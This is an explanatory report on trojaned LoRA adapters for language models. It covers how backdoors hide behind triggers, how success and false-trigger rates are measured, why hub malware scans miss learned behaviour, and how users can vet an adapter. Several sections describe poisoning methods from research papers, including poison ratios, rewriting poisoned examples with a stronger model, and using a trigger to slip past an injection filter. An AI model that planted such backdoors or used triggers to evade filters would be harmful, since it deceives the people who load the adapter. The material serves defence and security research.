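# Trojaned LoRA adapters: what a shared plugin module can hide and how to vet one before loading it

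## What a LoRA adapter is and what a trojan in one does

A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that gives an existing language model a new skill, such as answering medical questions or turning plain English into database queries. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a training method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The model that receives the adapter, called the base model, usually comes from a large, known developer. Most adapters come from individuals, who post thousands of them on hubs such as Hugging Face for anyone to download.

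A trojaned adapter does its advertised job but also carries a hidden behaviour, which appears only when a particular word, phrase, topic or condition is present in the input. A person who tries it on the advertised job will usually find that it works well. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of the software-security nonprofit's list of security risks, names malicious LoRA adapters as a danger to the base model. It adds that the descriptions posted with models do not guarantee where a model came from.

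### Weight matrices and low-rank changes

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. The layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, which is a table of numbers, to get an output Wx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each of the 4,096 output numbers is a weighted sum of all 4,096 input numbers, and the table holds 16,777,216 weights. Training sets these weights, which determine what the model can do.

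Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so it replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a table of changes the same size as W. Storing a fully fine-tuned model for each task therefore takes a lot of space. Hu and colleagues worked with GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, and a hundred fully fine-tuned versions would need about 35 terabytes.

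Their hypothesis was that the change a task requires is much simpler than the matrix it changes. LoRA therefore leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product stands in for the full table of changes:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the change counts. B starts out as all zeros, so BA is zero too and training begins from the unaltered base model. (Some of the attack papers write the product as AᵀB, with the shapes of the two matrices adjusted to match. It is the same construction.)

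For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, A and B each hold 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers. Together they hold 65,536 trained values, or 0.39% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix, and doubling the rank doubles the number of trained values.

The adapter's rank is 8 because A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. The adapter can therefore change this layer's output only along a mix of 8 fixed directions. The 8 numbers A computes from the input determine how far the output moves along each one.

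Eight measurements are few for learning a language but plenty for learning to react to a single phrase, which could take just one that is large when the phrase is present and close to zero otherwise. Backdoored adapters do seem to work something like this. *LoRAScan* (2026) found that at about 5% of the places where such an adapter attaches to the model, the output of A stays stable on clean inputs and spikes when a trigger appears.

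### Target modules and the files in a download

A transformer, the design behind current language models, has several weight matrices in each layer. The attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, has four, called query, key, value and output. The feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, has two in the original design and three in many recent models, usually named gate, up and down. Whoever trains an adapter chooses which matrices it changes, called its target modules.

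Hu and colleagues changed attention matrices only. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to the company's widely used PEFT library for training and loading adapters, the default is query and value, and a single setting extends the adapter to every linear layer. Real adapters vary a good deal. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, list the settings of four public ones:

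| Adapter | Job | Rank | α | Target modules | α/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLLM | Judging whether text is safe | 8 | 32 | query, value | 4 |
| AlpacaLlama | General chat | 16 | 16 | all attention and feed-forward | 1 |
| PII-Masker | Masking personal data | 16 | 32 | query, value | 2 |
| ChatDoctor | Medical questions | 16 | 32 | query, value | 2 |

Chen and colleagues also count the intermediate values between A and B across the whole model. SafetyLLM has 512 and AlpacaLlama has 3,584, so an attacker using AlpacaLlama's layout has seven times as many places to hide a trojan.

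Adapter files are small. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, at rank 4, and cut the storage for each GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes a backdoored adapter that the software company reproduced for a model with half a billion weights. The adapter had rank 16 and changed all seven attention and feed-forward matrices. It contained 8.8 million trained numbers, or 1.75% of the model, in a file of about 35 megabytes, and took about six minutes to train on a consumer graphics card.

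Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes the three files in a typical download. One holds the trained weights. Another is a short configuration file that records the rank, α, the target modules and the name of the base model. The third is a model card, a text description that the software does not need for loading. The user has to obtain the base model separately.

The configuration file deserves as much attention as the weights, because it affects what the weights do. Doubling α doubles the effect of the same A and B. A variant of the method divides α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself, so with α at 32 and rank 16 the multiplier is 8 instead of 2. Another field lets the producer train whole layers and ship them alongside the low-rank matrices. The rank limit does not apply to those layers, and a scan of only A and B would miss them. The producer also fills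 in the name of the base model, so a careful user compares it with the official release.

### Loading an adapter beside the model or folding it in

There are two ways to run an adapter. In the first, the software keeps A and B in memory next to the base model, computes Wx and (α/r)BAx separately, and adds the results. The user can switch off, replace or delete the adapter without changing the base model. In the second, the software adds (α/r)BA to W once and stores the sum as an ordinary weight matrix. This runs slightly faster because the model does no extra multiplication. Hugging Face calls this merging, but attack papers also use that word for combining several adapters into one, so this report calls it "folding in" for clarity.

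An adapter gives the same outputs, apart from rounding, whether its matrices A and B are kept separate or folded into the base model, and a backdoor works equally well either way. But when A and B are separate, a tester can run the same prompt with and without the adapter and attribute any difference to it. Hugging Face's library can fold the adapter in a way the user can undo, or it can discard the adapter after folding and leave a plain model with no adapter to switch off. Anyone who receives only the folded model needs a trusted copy of the base to work out what changed. *LoRAScan* found that defences detect less when they examine the combined model, because the base weights dilute the backdoor's signal.

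### Triggers, backdoors and how researchers score them

Suppose someone publishes an adapter that turns rough cooking notes into neat recipes, and it works well. But whenever the notes mention a picnic, the recipe ends with a recommendation for Bramblewick jam, a brand invented for this example. The word "picnic" is the trigger, and the hidden link between that word and the jam is the backdoor.

To measure the backdoor, a tester who knows the trigger feeds in 200 notes that mention a picnic, and 188 of the resulting recipes include the jam. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears, is 94%. The tester then feeds in 1,000 notes that don't mention a picnic, and 20 of the recipes include the jam. The false trigger rate, the share of untriggered inputs on which the behaviour appears, is 2%. Task performance is the adapter's score on its advertised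 skill, here the quality of the recipes. An attacker wants a high success rate, a false trigger rate near zero, and task performance no worse than a clean adapter's.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, achieved all of this with an adapter that flags prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack an AI application's instructions. Lelle trained one adapter on clean data and another on data that included poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the wrong answer. Both adapters scored 95.7% on the ordinary test set and caught 91.7% of the injections in it, so these scores could not have shown which adapter was trojaned. When Lelle added the trigger to those same injections, the clean adapter failed on 1.7% of them and the trojaned one failed on all of them. This was one pair of training runs with 60 injections, so the exact match in the ordinary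 scores is partly due to chance.

Low false trigger rates are harder to get than high success rates. Chen and colleagues applied several attack methods to their four adapters. On the chatbot, one of the simpler methods had an attack success rate of 86% but a false trigger rate of 78%. A backdoor like that hardly depends on its trigger, so an ordinary user would soon notice it. On the safety judge, the method Chen and colleagues designed had a success rate of 82% and a false trigger rate of 7%.

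The clean safety judge already passed harmful text as safe on 4.7% of untriggered inputs, so the backdoor accounts for only about two percentage points of the 7%. When the attacker's chosen output is also an error the clean adapter often makes, a false trigger rate means little without the clean adapter's rate for comparison. The rate also depends on which untriggered inputs are tested. Chen and colleagues found that phrases close to the true trigger set off the backdoor more often than distant ones. In the recipe example, a tester who tries notes about garden parties will probably see jam more often than one who tries only notes about soup.

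Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Lelle counted only injections that carried the trigger, and treated an unreadable answer as a success for the attacker. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted harmful requests that carried the trigger and drew the response the attacker wanted.

A trigger can be a topic or an implied instruction as well as an odd-looking string. Huo and colleagues tested their defence against five kinds of attack, which used a fixed word, an implied instruction, a context, a composite trigger and several triggers at once. Chen and colleagues gave the medical adapter a topic as its trigger, and with their main method the model recommended a certain brand of medicine in response to 67% of the test questions on that topic. Topic triggers are awkward to test for because there is no single string to search for.

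### What the attacker controls

Researchers broadly describe the same attacker, and Lelle does so most plainly. The attacker produces the adapter, and so controls its training data, its training procedure and the description posted with it. They can also test it as much as they like before releasing it. They cannot change the base model, which is public and which anyone can verify by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. They also cannot alter the software the user runs the model in, or insert text into a user's prompts.

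The user has the adapter's weights, the base model's weights and the stated task, and can run any test. They don't have the training data or the trigger, and don't reliably know who made the adapter. This scenario excludes compromised base models, and checks that compare an adapter with its base depend on the base being clean.

*The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways an attacker who cannot write the user's prompts can still get the trigger into them. The attacker can choose a phrase that people doing this kind of task tend to type anyway, encourage a certain phrase in the adapter's description, or plant the trigger in documents that the victim will later process with the model. Some applications take in text from outsiders by design, so the attacker can submit the trigger directly. For example, anyone who knows the trigger for Lelle's injection filter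 can get past it by including the trigger in their own message. So the assumption that the attacker cannot control the prompts holds for someone using a model alone, but is weaker for an application that reads email or web pages.

The attacker depends on people downloading the adapter. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) addresses an old objection to research on backdoored language models, that people have little reason to download a stranger's whole model when well-known companies give away good ones. The objection is weaker for adapters, which are small and offer skills that the big releases lack. Adapter users also habitually download strangers' adapters and try them immediately on their own models, a practice called share-and-play. Dong and colleagues count popularity among the attacker's goals. They expect a malicious adapter to attract users by beating existing ones on performance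 or functionality, and suggest that an attacker could pass it off as a leaderboard favourite or as one specialised for a field such as medicine.

Chen and colleagues define the remaining goals formally. Let M(x) be the output with the honest adapter on input x, and M′(x) the output with the trojaned one. On inputs from the advertised task, M′(x) should be about the same as M(x). On triggered inputs, M′(x) should fall within a set of outputs the attacker has chosen. On all other inputs, the two should differ by less than a small amount ε. These goals conflict, because training the backdoor harder raises its success rate but tends to damage performance on the task or activate the behaviour without the trigger, which is how the chatbot above ended up with a false trigger rate of 78%.

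*LoRAScan* lists harmful content, malicious code, political propaganda and covert advertising as outputs an attacker might choose. The damage depends heavily on where the adapter runs. A biased sentence in a chat window may do little harm, but the same mechanism can do much more in a filter or in a program that executes commands.

### Malicious code, weakened safety and backdoors

People use similar words for three different problems with downloaded models, and a check that finds one of them can miss the others completely.

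Malicious code is a problem with the file format. Many model files use pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run whatever code its author put inside. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns users about this, and *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) treats it as a continuing risk on model hubs. The security company Rapid7 found model files on Hugging Face that run system commands when loaded. Its *From .pth to p0wned* calls these "embedded backdoors", although "backdoor" can also mean a trojan in the model's weights. Malicious code in the file needs no trigger in a prompt and has nothing to do with what the model writes.

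The safetensors format addresses this problem. A safetensors file contains a short header and raw numbers, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading one cannot run arbitrary code. An outside security audit commissioned by the research group EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI found no critical flaw that would allow it, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Hugging Face's library now saves adapters as safetensors by default, though it still supports an older format based on pickle. Safetensors protects the computer that loads the file, but it does not keep out a backdoor, which consists of ordinary numbers in A and B that the format stores like any others.

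Weakened safety affects the model's behaviour on every input. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo that training. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which this happened as a side effect of fine-tuning and other work in which attackers did it on purpose. In this earlier work, LoRA was mainly a way to fine-tune with less compute. A tester can detect the change by sending a set of harmful requests to the model with the adapter on and then off, and counting the refusals each time.

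A backdoor passes that test because it stays inactive until the trigger appears, and the tester does not know the trigger. A backdoor can also weaken safety. Huo and colleagues study adapters for solving arithmetic word problems whose backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Such an adapter could pass a refusal test run without the trigger, so a clean result would show only that the adapter has not weakened safety in general.

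### Other shared modules with the same problem

LoRA adapters are the most common small add-on for language models, but other add-ons carry the same risk, because it comes from loading trained numbers that a stranger supplied and not from the low-rank formula. Dong and colleagues count a weight delta, the full table of differences between a fine-tuned model and its original, as a kind of adapter. A delta can change a matrix in any direction, so it gives an attacker more freedom than A and B do. A soft prompt is a short run of trained vectors that the software places in front of the user's text without changing the model's weights. Huo and colleagues cite earlier work that put backdoors into soft prompts. Image generators are also exposed through their own LoRA adapters. *When LoRA Betrays* describes one that produces a picture of the attacker's choosing when the prompt contains the trigger,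 with an attack success rate of 99.8%.

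## How adapters are shared and what the hubs check

The best-known place to share an adapter for a language model is the Hugging Face hub. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it grew during 2025 to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, including adapters. Anyone with an account can upload an adapter, and a stranger can have it running a few minutes later. The hub scans the files for malicious code but does not test what the adapter has learned.

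### From an upload to a running model

An uploader creates a repository, which is a folder with a version history, and puts the adapter's files in it. Hugging Face displays the model card as a web page. The page for each base model has an "Adapter" tab listing the adapters made for it, so someone who already uses Meta's Llama can browse them there. An entry in that list does not mean Meta has looked at the adapter.

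A user loads an adapter by giving its repository's name to a loading program. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes how the company's Transformers library can load, add, switch and delete adapters on a base model. Unless the user specifies a version, the library fetches the current one, so the uploader can replace the weights after the user has checked them.

Some software can also swap adapters while the base model stays in memory, which users call hot-swapping. *LoRATK*, by Liu and colleagues, names ExLlamaV2, LoRA eXchange and vLLM as programs that do this. Hot-swapping is practical because adapters are so much smaller than base models. The four public adapters used in *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) range from 13 to 105 megabytes, while their base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has 8 billion weights and takes up about 16 gigabytes at two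 bytes per weight.

According to Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026), vLLM can load only LoRA adapters, but the company's library now converts some other adapter types to LoRA. A LoRA file may therefore have started as another type of adapter.

People also share adapters outside the hubs. Liu and colleagues describe communities where people have a language model play a fictional character, often in sexual role-play, and use LoRA adapters to give the character its personality. Many of these groups meet on Discord, and people also discuss the practice on public Reddit forums such as r/LocalLLaMA. Liu and colleagues say they are not deeply involved in these communities, and they do not estimate how many adapters circulate there. If one member sends a file directly to another, no hub scans it.

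### How many adapters there are

On 8 May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted the adapters on Hugging Face for four popular base models, and read the configuration files to see how many were LoRA:

| Base model | Shared adapters | LoRA adapters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,909 | 1,836 | 96% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 936 | 896 | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 850 | 783 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 848 | 796 | 94% |

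A search of the whole site for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results. Later figures are higher, though they count slightly different things. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, put the number of LoRA adapters on the hub in the hundreds of thousands, with more than 1,000 fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct alone. They wanted adapters they could reuse, so they excluded those with no licence information, those in formats other than safetensors, unusual types and a few with broken weights, which left 958.

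LoRA remains the standard lightweight fine-tuning method. In June 2026, Hugging Face looked at 20,834 model cards that mention exactly one such method, and 98.4% of them mention LoRA.

But Llama is no longer the most popular starting point. Constellation Research cites a 2026 Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. That is 4.7 times Llama's total, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Users added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Only some of these are adapters, because derivatives also include compressed copies and fully fine-tuned models.

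People also share adapters for image generators. *When LoRA Betrays* reports that a popular adapter on Civitai, a hub for image models, can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads. In *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), 22.3% of requests to one image service used an adapter.

### Why people try a stranger's adapter

People who would not use an unknown base model still try unknown adapters, mainly for skills that the big releases lack. No large company publishes an adapter for each fictional character or each hospital's style of note, so a stranger's adapter is often the only one available. Liu and colleagues point out that adapter sharing has no central publisher like Meta for Llama.

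Deleting an adapter restores the original base model, but it doesn't undo anything that happened while the adapter was loaded, such as a trojaned adapter leading a program to send an email or approve a message.

The gain from a stranger's adapter is often modest. Liu, Je and colleagues tested their 958 adapters on 62 tasks, using 100 examples of each task to adjust how strongly each adapter affected each part of the model. The best adapters achieved relative gains of more than 5% over the base model on several tasks, but gains of 1% to 5% were more common. Few did meaningfully better than a new adapter that the researchers trained on the same 100 examples. A user with a hundred good examples and a suitable graphics card can therefore often avoid the risk by training their own adapter, with little loss in performance. Most of the tasks had a measurable right answer, though, so the result may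 not apply to something like a character's voice.

Aharon and colleagues also tested their four adapters one at a time. The maths adapter raised the score on a set of 500 maths problems from 15.4% to 16.4%, a gain smaller than the standard error of 1.6 points. The coding adapter scored 59.8% on a coding test, compared with 62.8% for the base model alone, and this difference could also be due to chance. It is therefore fairly ordinary for an adapter to do little for its advertised skill, and weak performance is not a sign of tampering.

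### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the company runs every file in a repository through a malware scanner. A scan starts whenever someone commits a change or visits the repository's page. Scanned files get an "ok" or "infected" badge. A missing badge does not mean the file passed, because the scan may still be pending or may have failed. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, the page warns visitors, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it.

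Several outside companies help check files on the hub. Cisco announced that it would scan every public file with an updated version of ClamAV, an antivirus engine. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (Carreira and Quintero) describes a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, to check more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories against the service's database of known malware.

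Other scanners look for code that runs when someone loads a model, which is the danger with pickle files. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the company uses its own tool, picklescan, alongside scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's scanner covers pickle, Keras and other file exploits.

In JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, a scanner first finds models that execute code during loading. Further analysis then determines whether that code is malicious, since code inside a weight file can be harmless. JFrog also warns that Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label is unreliable, because some models with the label are harmless and some malicious models don't have it.

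These checks don't test how an adapter behaves. The security menu in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, pickle exploits and secrets (passwords and access keys left in a file by mistake), but none for backdoors in a model's weights. *When LoRA Betrays* says that the main model-sharing communities generally don't audit LoRA adapters for backdoors, and Chen and colleagues add that no recognised body certifies adapters.

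### Why a file scan cannot find a learned behaviour

If the earlier recipe adapter's weights are in safetensors format, neither its trigger word, "picnic", nor the jam name it produces, "Bramblewick", appears in the file. The base model can already read the first word and write the second, and the adapter's weights make it write "Bramblewick" when it reads "picnic".

A clean recipe adapter with the same rank and target modules would have the same matrix names and sizes, and only the numbers would differ. A scanner that looks for executable code would correctly find none in either file.

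Malware databases don't solve the problem either, because they only match files, or parts of files, that someone has already identified as malicious. A database could catch an exact copy of a trojaned adapter after somebody had reported it. But if the attacker retrained the same backdoor from a different random starting point, the weights would differ and the file would no longer match.

Finding a backdoor requires looking for unusual patterns in the weights or running the adapter and studying its output. The file format doesn't help, since all 958 adapters that Liu, Je and colleagues kept were in safetensors, and any of them could in principle contain a backdoor.

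### What a user can check about the source

A user can start with the publisher's account name, but a familiar adapter can come from an unfamiliar account. In the attack that Chen and colleagues study, the attacker downloads a popular adapter, adds a backdoor and posts the result as a new upload. A user who finds the original can compare the two files' hashes. If the hashes differ, the new upload is not an exact copy, even if its model card describes it as one. Download counts are weak evidence of safety, since an attacker could promote a trojaned adapter on social media, as Dong and colleagues suggest.

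Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes with GPG, a widely used encryption tool. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key made the change, which helps if someone else has broken into the account, but it does not show that the holder is honest. The hub's security menu also includes "Trusted Publishers". The menu marks this feature "CI/CD", meaning automated build systems, so it concerns how files get uploaded and does not mean the company has vetted the uploader.

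#### Base-model version and configuration

Mistakes about the base model are common enough to check for. Aharon and colleagues randomly sampled 80 adapters from Hugging Face's search results, 40 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 40 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. They checked whether each configuration file named exactly the right base model and whether the weight changes were large enough to have a real effect. Only 6 of the 80 passed both checks. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 were for a different base model.

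This result shows how easily a user could pick an unsuitable adapter by relying on search results without opening the configuration file. It does not mean that more than nine in ten public adapters are faulty. A search for Mistral 7B adapters mostly returns ones for versions 0.1 and 0.2, which may work well on those versions.

One adapter was listed on its hub page as compatible with Llama 3.1, but the base model in its configuration file was Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a combination of four other adapters, the share of 1,319 school maths problems solved fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. They also compared the model's output with and without the adapter on ten short prompts, and it changed the output about as much as ordinary adapters did. A quick trial therefore would not have revealed the problem, which they could see from one line of the configuration file.

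However, the uploader writes the line that names the base model. Checking it catches honest mistakes, but an attacker can fill in the correct model. Aharon and colleagues say that an adapter can pass their checks and still contain a backdoor, which they treat as a separate problem.

They also checked any tokenizer files that came with an adapter. A tokenizer splits text into the pieces a model reads, and an adapter's copy should normally match the base model's. The one mismatch was in a supposed coding adapter whose weight changes were so small that it had practically no effect.

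Aharon and colleagues recorded part of the hash of each adapter file they used, so that others can identify the same files even if the uploaders later change the repositories. Users can also compare hashes to confirm that an adapter file hasn't changed since they tested it, though the test itself may have missed a trojan.

#### Training data

If an uploader publishes the training data, a user can search it for suspicious examples. Few uploaders do. Chen and colleagues examined 311 LoRA adapters and sorted them by how much of the training data was available:

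| Training data | Adapters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | 221 | 71% |
| Semi-public | 55 | 18% |
| Fully public | 35 | 11% |

"Semi-public" means that the uploader modified a public dataset but did not release the code for the changes. Chen and colleagues add this group to the fully private one to get their headline figure of 89%. They describe the figure differently in their introduction, where it seems to include adapters trained directly on public datasets, but the counts in the appendix place those in the other 11%. They do not explain in the appendix how they chose the 311 adapters, so the percentages may not hold for the hub as a whole.

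Even for the 35 fully public cases, the user relies on the uploader's word about the training data. An attacker could name a clean public dataset and train on it plus a few hundred poisoned examples. The user could train a new adapter on the named data and compare the two, but ordinary training is partly random, so the weights would differ even if the uploader had told the truth. The user could also simply use the new adapter instead of the shared one.

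### Whether anyone has found a trojaned adapter in the wild

Dong and colleagues told Hugging Face about their attacks. The company acknowledged the report and recommended a platform where people report vulnerabilities. The researchers went through the projects reported there and found no trojaned adapters.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no trojaned adapters existed. The search covered a list of reports and did not test the adapters on the hub, and it cannot rule out discoveries made since the paper came out at a conference in 2025. A trojaned adapter is also unlikely to be reported, because the hub's scanners don't check for backdoors, most users will never type the trigger, and someone who does may take the strange output for an ordinary mistake by the model. If one in every 1,000 adapters on a hub with 200,000 of them had a backdoor, there would be 200 trojaned adapters, and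 the list of reports could still be empty.

Attackers do upload malicious files to model hubs. JFrog says that they are already trying to insert "backdoors" into models on Hugging Face, but, like Rapid7, it uses the word to mean malicious code in the file. These cases show that attackers consider model hubs worth the effort, but not that anyone has trained a hidden behaviour into an adapter and released it.

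The success rates in the research literature come from adapters that researchers trojaned themselves. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists releasing a trojaned adapter on a sharing platform as one of four ways to attack a model, but does not estimate how often such attacks happen. To estimate how common trojaned adapters are, researchers would have to take a large random sample from a hub and test it with a method whose detection rate they already know.

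## Hiding a trigger while the adapter still does its advertised job

Attackers usually make a trojaned adapter by poisoning its training data. They mix ordinary examples of the advertised task with some that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want, then train the adapter as normal. In several experiments, a few poisoned examples per hundred were enough, and the adapter's score on its advertised task hardly changed.

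### Why a few examples are enough

Suppose the recipe adapter's training set has 980 ordinary pairs of notes and recipes, plus 20 poisoned pairs in which the notes mention a picnic and the recipe recommends Bramblewick jam. Training adjusts A and B to reduce the total error over all 1,000 pairs. An adapter that never mentions the jam gets the 20 poisoned pairs wrong, and one that always mentions it gets the other 980 wrong. The error is lowest when the adapter mentions the jam only after "picnic", so ordinary training tends to produce the backdoor. The poisoned pairs all shift the weights in the same direction, and no ordinary pair counteracts this because none mentions a picnic.

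The ordinary training pairs also help the attacker, since they teach the adapter when not to produce the planted output. Dong and colleagues warn that if the attacker poisons every example, the false trigger rate can exceed 90%.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, describe the attacker's aim in terms of gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how the error on an example would change if that weight moved slightly. Call the gradient g_c for a clean example and g_p for a poisoned one. A training step of size η on the poisoned example changes the weights by −ηg_p, and so changes the error on the clean example by about

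−η(g_c · g_p)

The dot product g_c · g_p is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. Learning the backdoor then has almost no effect on the clean example, so the attacker wants the dot product to be as close to zero as possible.

A low-rank adapter may have room for both its advertised skill and a backdoor, because it usually changes dozens of matrices and the backdoor may need very little room in any of them. Low rank could still make this harder. Dong and colleagues point out that a LoRA adapter has far fewer trained parameters than a fully fine-tuned model, so it has less capacity to memorise a link between a trigger and a response. At rank 8, the skill and the backdoor have to share eight directions in each matrix. If the skill needed all eight, the backdoor could only fit by displacing part of it.

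### An early experiment on Llama 2

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (2024), one of the first tests on adapters, Liu and colleagues trained a coding adapter and a maths adapter for Llama 2 7B, which is now well out of date. They gave each adapter one of two backdoors. One made the model answer questions about Joe Biden negatively, and the other made it mention Amazon when someone asked about OpenAI.

GPT-3.5 wrote the poisoned examples, although its safety training interfered with some requests. The researchers needed only 1% to 2% as many poisoned examples as examples of the advertised skill. That is roughly 200 to 400 for the coding adapter, which had about 20,000 training examples, and 8 to 16 for the maths adapter, which had about 800.

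| Adapter | Task score | Positivity about Biden (0–100) | Answers naming Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter, coding test | 0.174 | – | – |
| Clean coding adapter | 0.198 | 73 | 0% |
| Coding adapter, Biden backdoor | 0.220 | 30 | – |
| Coding adapter, Amazon backdoor | 0.194 | – | 85% |
| No adapter, maths test | 0.277 | – | – |
| Clean maths adapter | 0.302 | 76 | 0% |
| Maths adapter, Biden backdoor | 0.293 | 32 | – |
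| Maths adapter, Amazon backdoor | 0.299 | – | 92.5% |

The task score is the share of problems the model solved on either MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, or MathQA, a set of maths questions. The positivity figure, which fell from 73 to 30, is GPT-3.5's rating of the answers' tone, not a count of positive answers.

The coding scores show no obvious damage from the backdoors, but they can't show much more. MBPP has 500 test problems, so the gap between 0.194 and 0.198 is two problems. Each score has a standard error of about 0.018, so chance could also explain the higher score of the adapter with the Biden backdoor. In maths, the Biden backdoor erased more than a third of the clean adapter's gain over the base model. A user would be unlikely to notice, because they would have no clean copy for comparison and would see only that the adapter improved on the base model. The published tables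 also omit the false trigger rate, so they don't show how often Amazon turned up in answers about other subjects.

Liu and colleagues looked at where the maths adapter stored its backdoors by removing one type of target module at a time. Without the feed-forward matrices, the share of answers naming Amazon fell from 92.5% to 35% and positivity about Biden rose from 32 to 69, but the maths score did not fall. Removing any one of the four attention matrices had a smaller effect, and the Amazon rate stayed between 75% and 95%. The backdoor and the maths skill were therefore largely in different parts of this adapter, which fits the idea that their gradients interfere little. The researchers also took this as a sign that an attacker could train a backdoor separately and merge it into someone else's adapter.

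Lelle later found a similar pattern in a trojaned injection filter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Interfering with the output of one feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%, but doing the same to the attention value matrix never brought the rate below 47%. Lelle ran this test on only one trojaned adapter.

### Rewriting poisoned examples so that they read naturally

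In the simplest form of poisoning, the attacker adds a fixed trigger phrase to the start or end of a question and a fixed sentence to the start or end of the answer. Dong and colleagues used this as their baseline. On Meta's original LLaMA models, they found that it needed a large share of poisoned data, such as 30%, to succeed. It worked better when the trigger and the planted sentence came at the start. A model writes from left to right, so when the planted sentence belongs at the end of a long answer, a lot of unrelated text separates it from the trigger.

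Dong and colleagues' improved attack, called POLISHED, uses a stronger language model, GPT-3.5 in their tests, to rewrite the crudely poisoned examples. The model first blends the trigger into the question. It then either paraphrases the original answer and the planted content into one fluent text, which they call regeneration, or writes a new answer that includes the planted content. The attacker trains the adapter on the rewritten examples. Rewriting a dataset cost less than $20.

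In one example, a user asks how to build a PC. The baseline adds a stock request to the end of the question, and the model answers normally, then adds a sentence with the attacker's link. In the POLISHED version, the question is itself a request for websites about building a PC, and the model recommends the attacker's site as a reputable guide. The second answer is more convincing, and its trigger is closer to a type of request than to a fixed phrase.

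An attacker who publishes only the adapter has little need to disguise the training data, since nobody else will read it. But the disguise also makes the answers more natural and, on LLaMA, strengthens the backdoor. Dong and colleagues report that POLISHED planted the link more often than the baseline on LLaMA. The difference was clearest when they used adapters trained with 30% poisoned data on four fine-tuned variants of LLaMA 7B. The baseline adapters produced the link in at most 2% of triggered answers, compared with 38% to 71% for POLISHED with regeneration. The gap was smaller on the 33B variants, and on one of them the baseline did slightly better.

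The rewriting weakened the attack on ChatGLM2, a Chinese-English model with 6 billion weights. Dong and colleagues trained it on Chinese medical questions and planted a recommendation for an invented drug. With 1% poisoned data, about 100 examples, the baseline named the drug in more than 90% of triggered answers, compared with fewer than 20% for POLISHED.

Dong and colleagues attribute this to variety in the rewritten text. Of the regenerated sentences containing the planted content, 44% were distinct in the English data, compared with 97% in the Chinese data. A repeated sentence gives the adapter the same words to memorise each time, but in Chinese it had to learn the drug's name from about a hundred different sentences. They also suspect that GPT-3.5 followed their rewriting instructions less well in Chinese. Poisoned text with natural, varied wording looks less suspicious than repetitive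 text but is harder for the adapter to learn.

#### Quality and false triggers

The POLISHED adapters behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent. The highest false trigger rate in any setting tested was 0.97%. Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare LLaMA 33B's answers to 80 ordinary questions with GPT-3.5's. With a clean adapter, LLaMA won 19 comparisons, tied 16 and lost 45. With the regeneration version of POLISHED at 30% poisoned data, it won 12, tied 24 and lost 44. The researchers stress that losses did not increase, but wins also fell, so it is safer to conclude that quality stayed about the same than that it improved.

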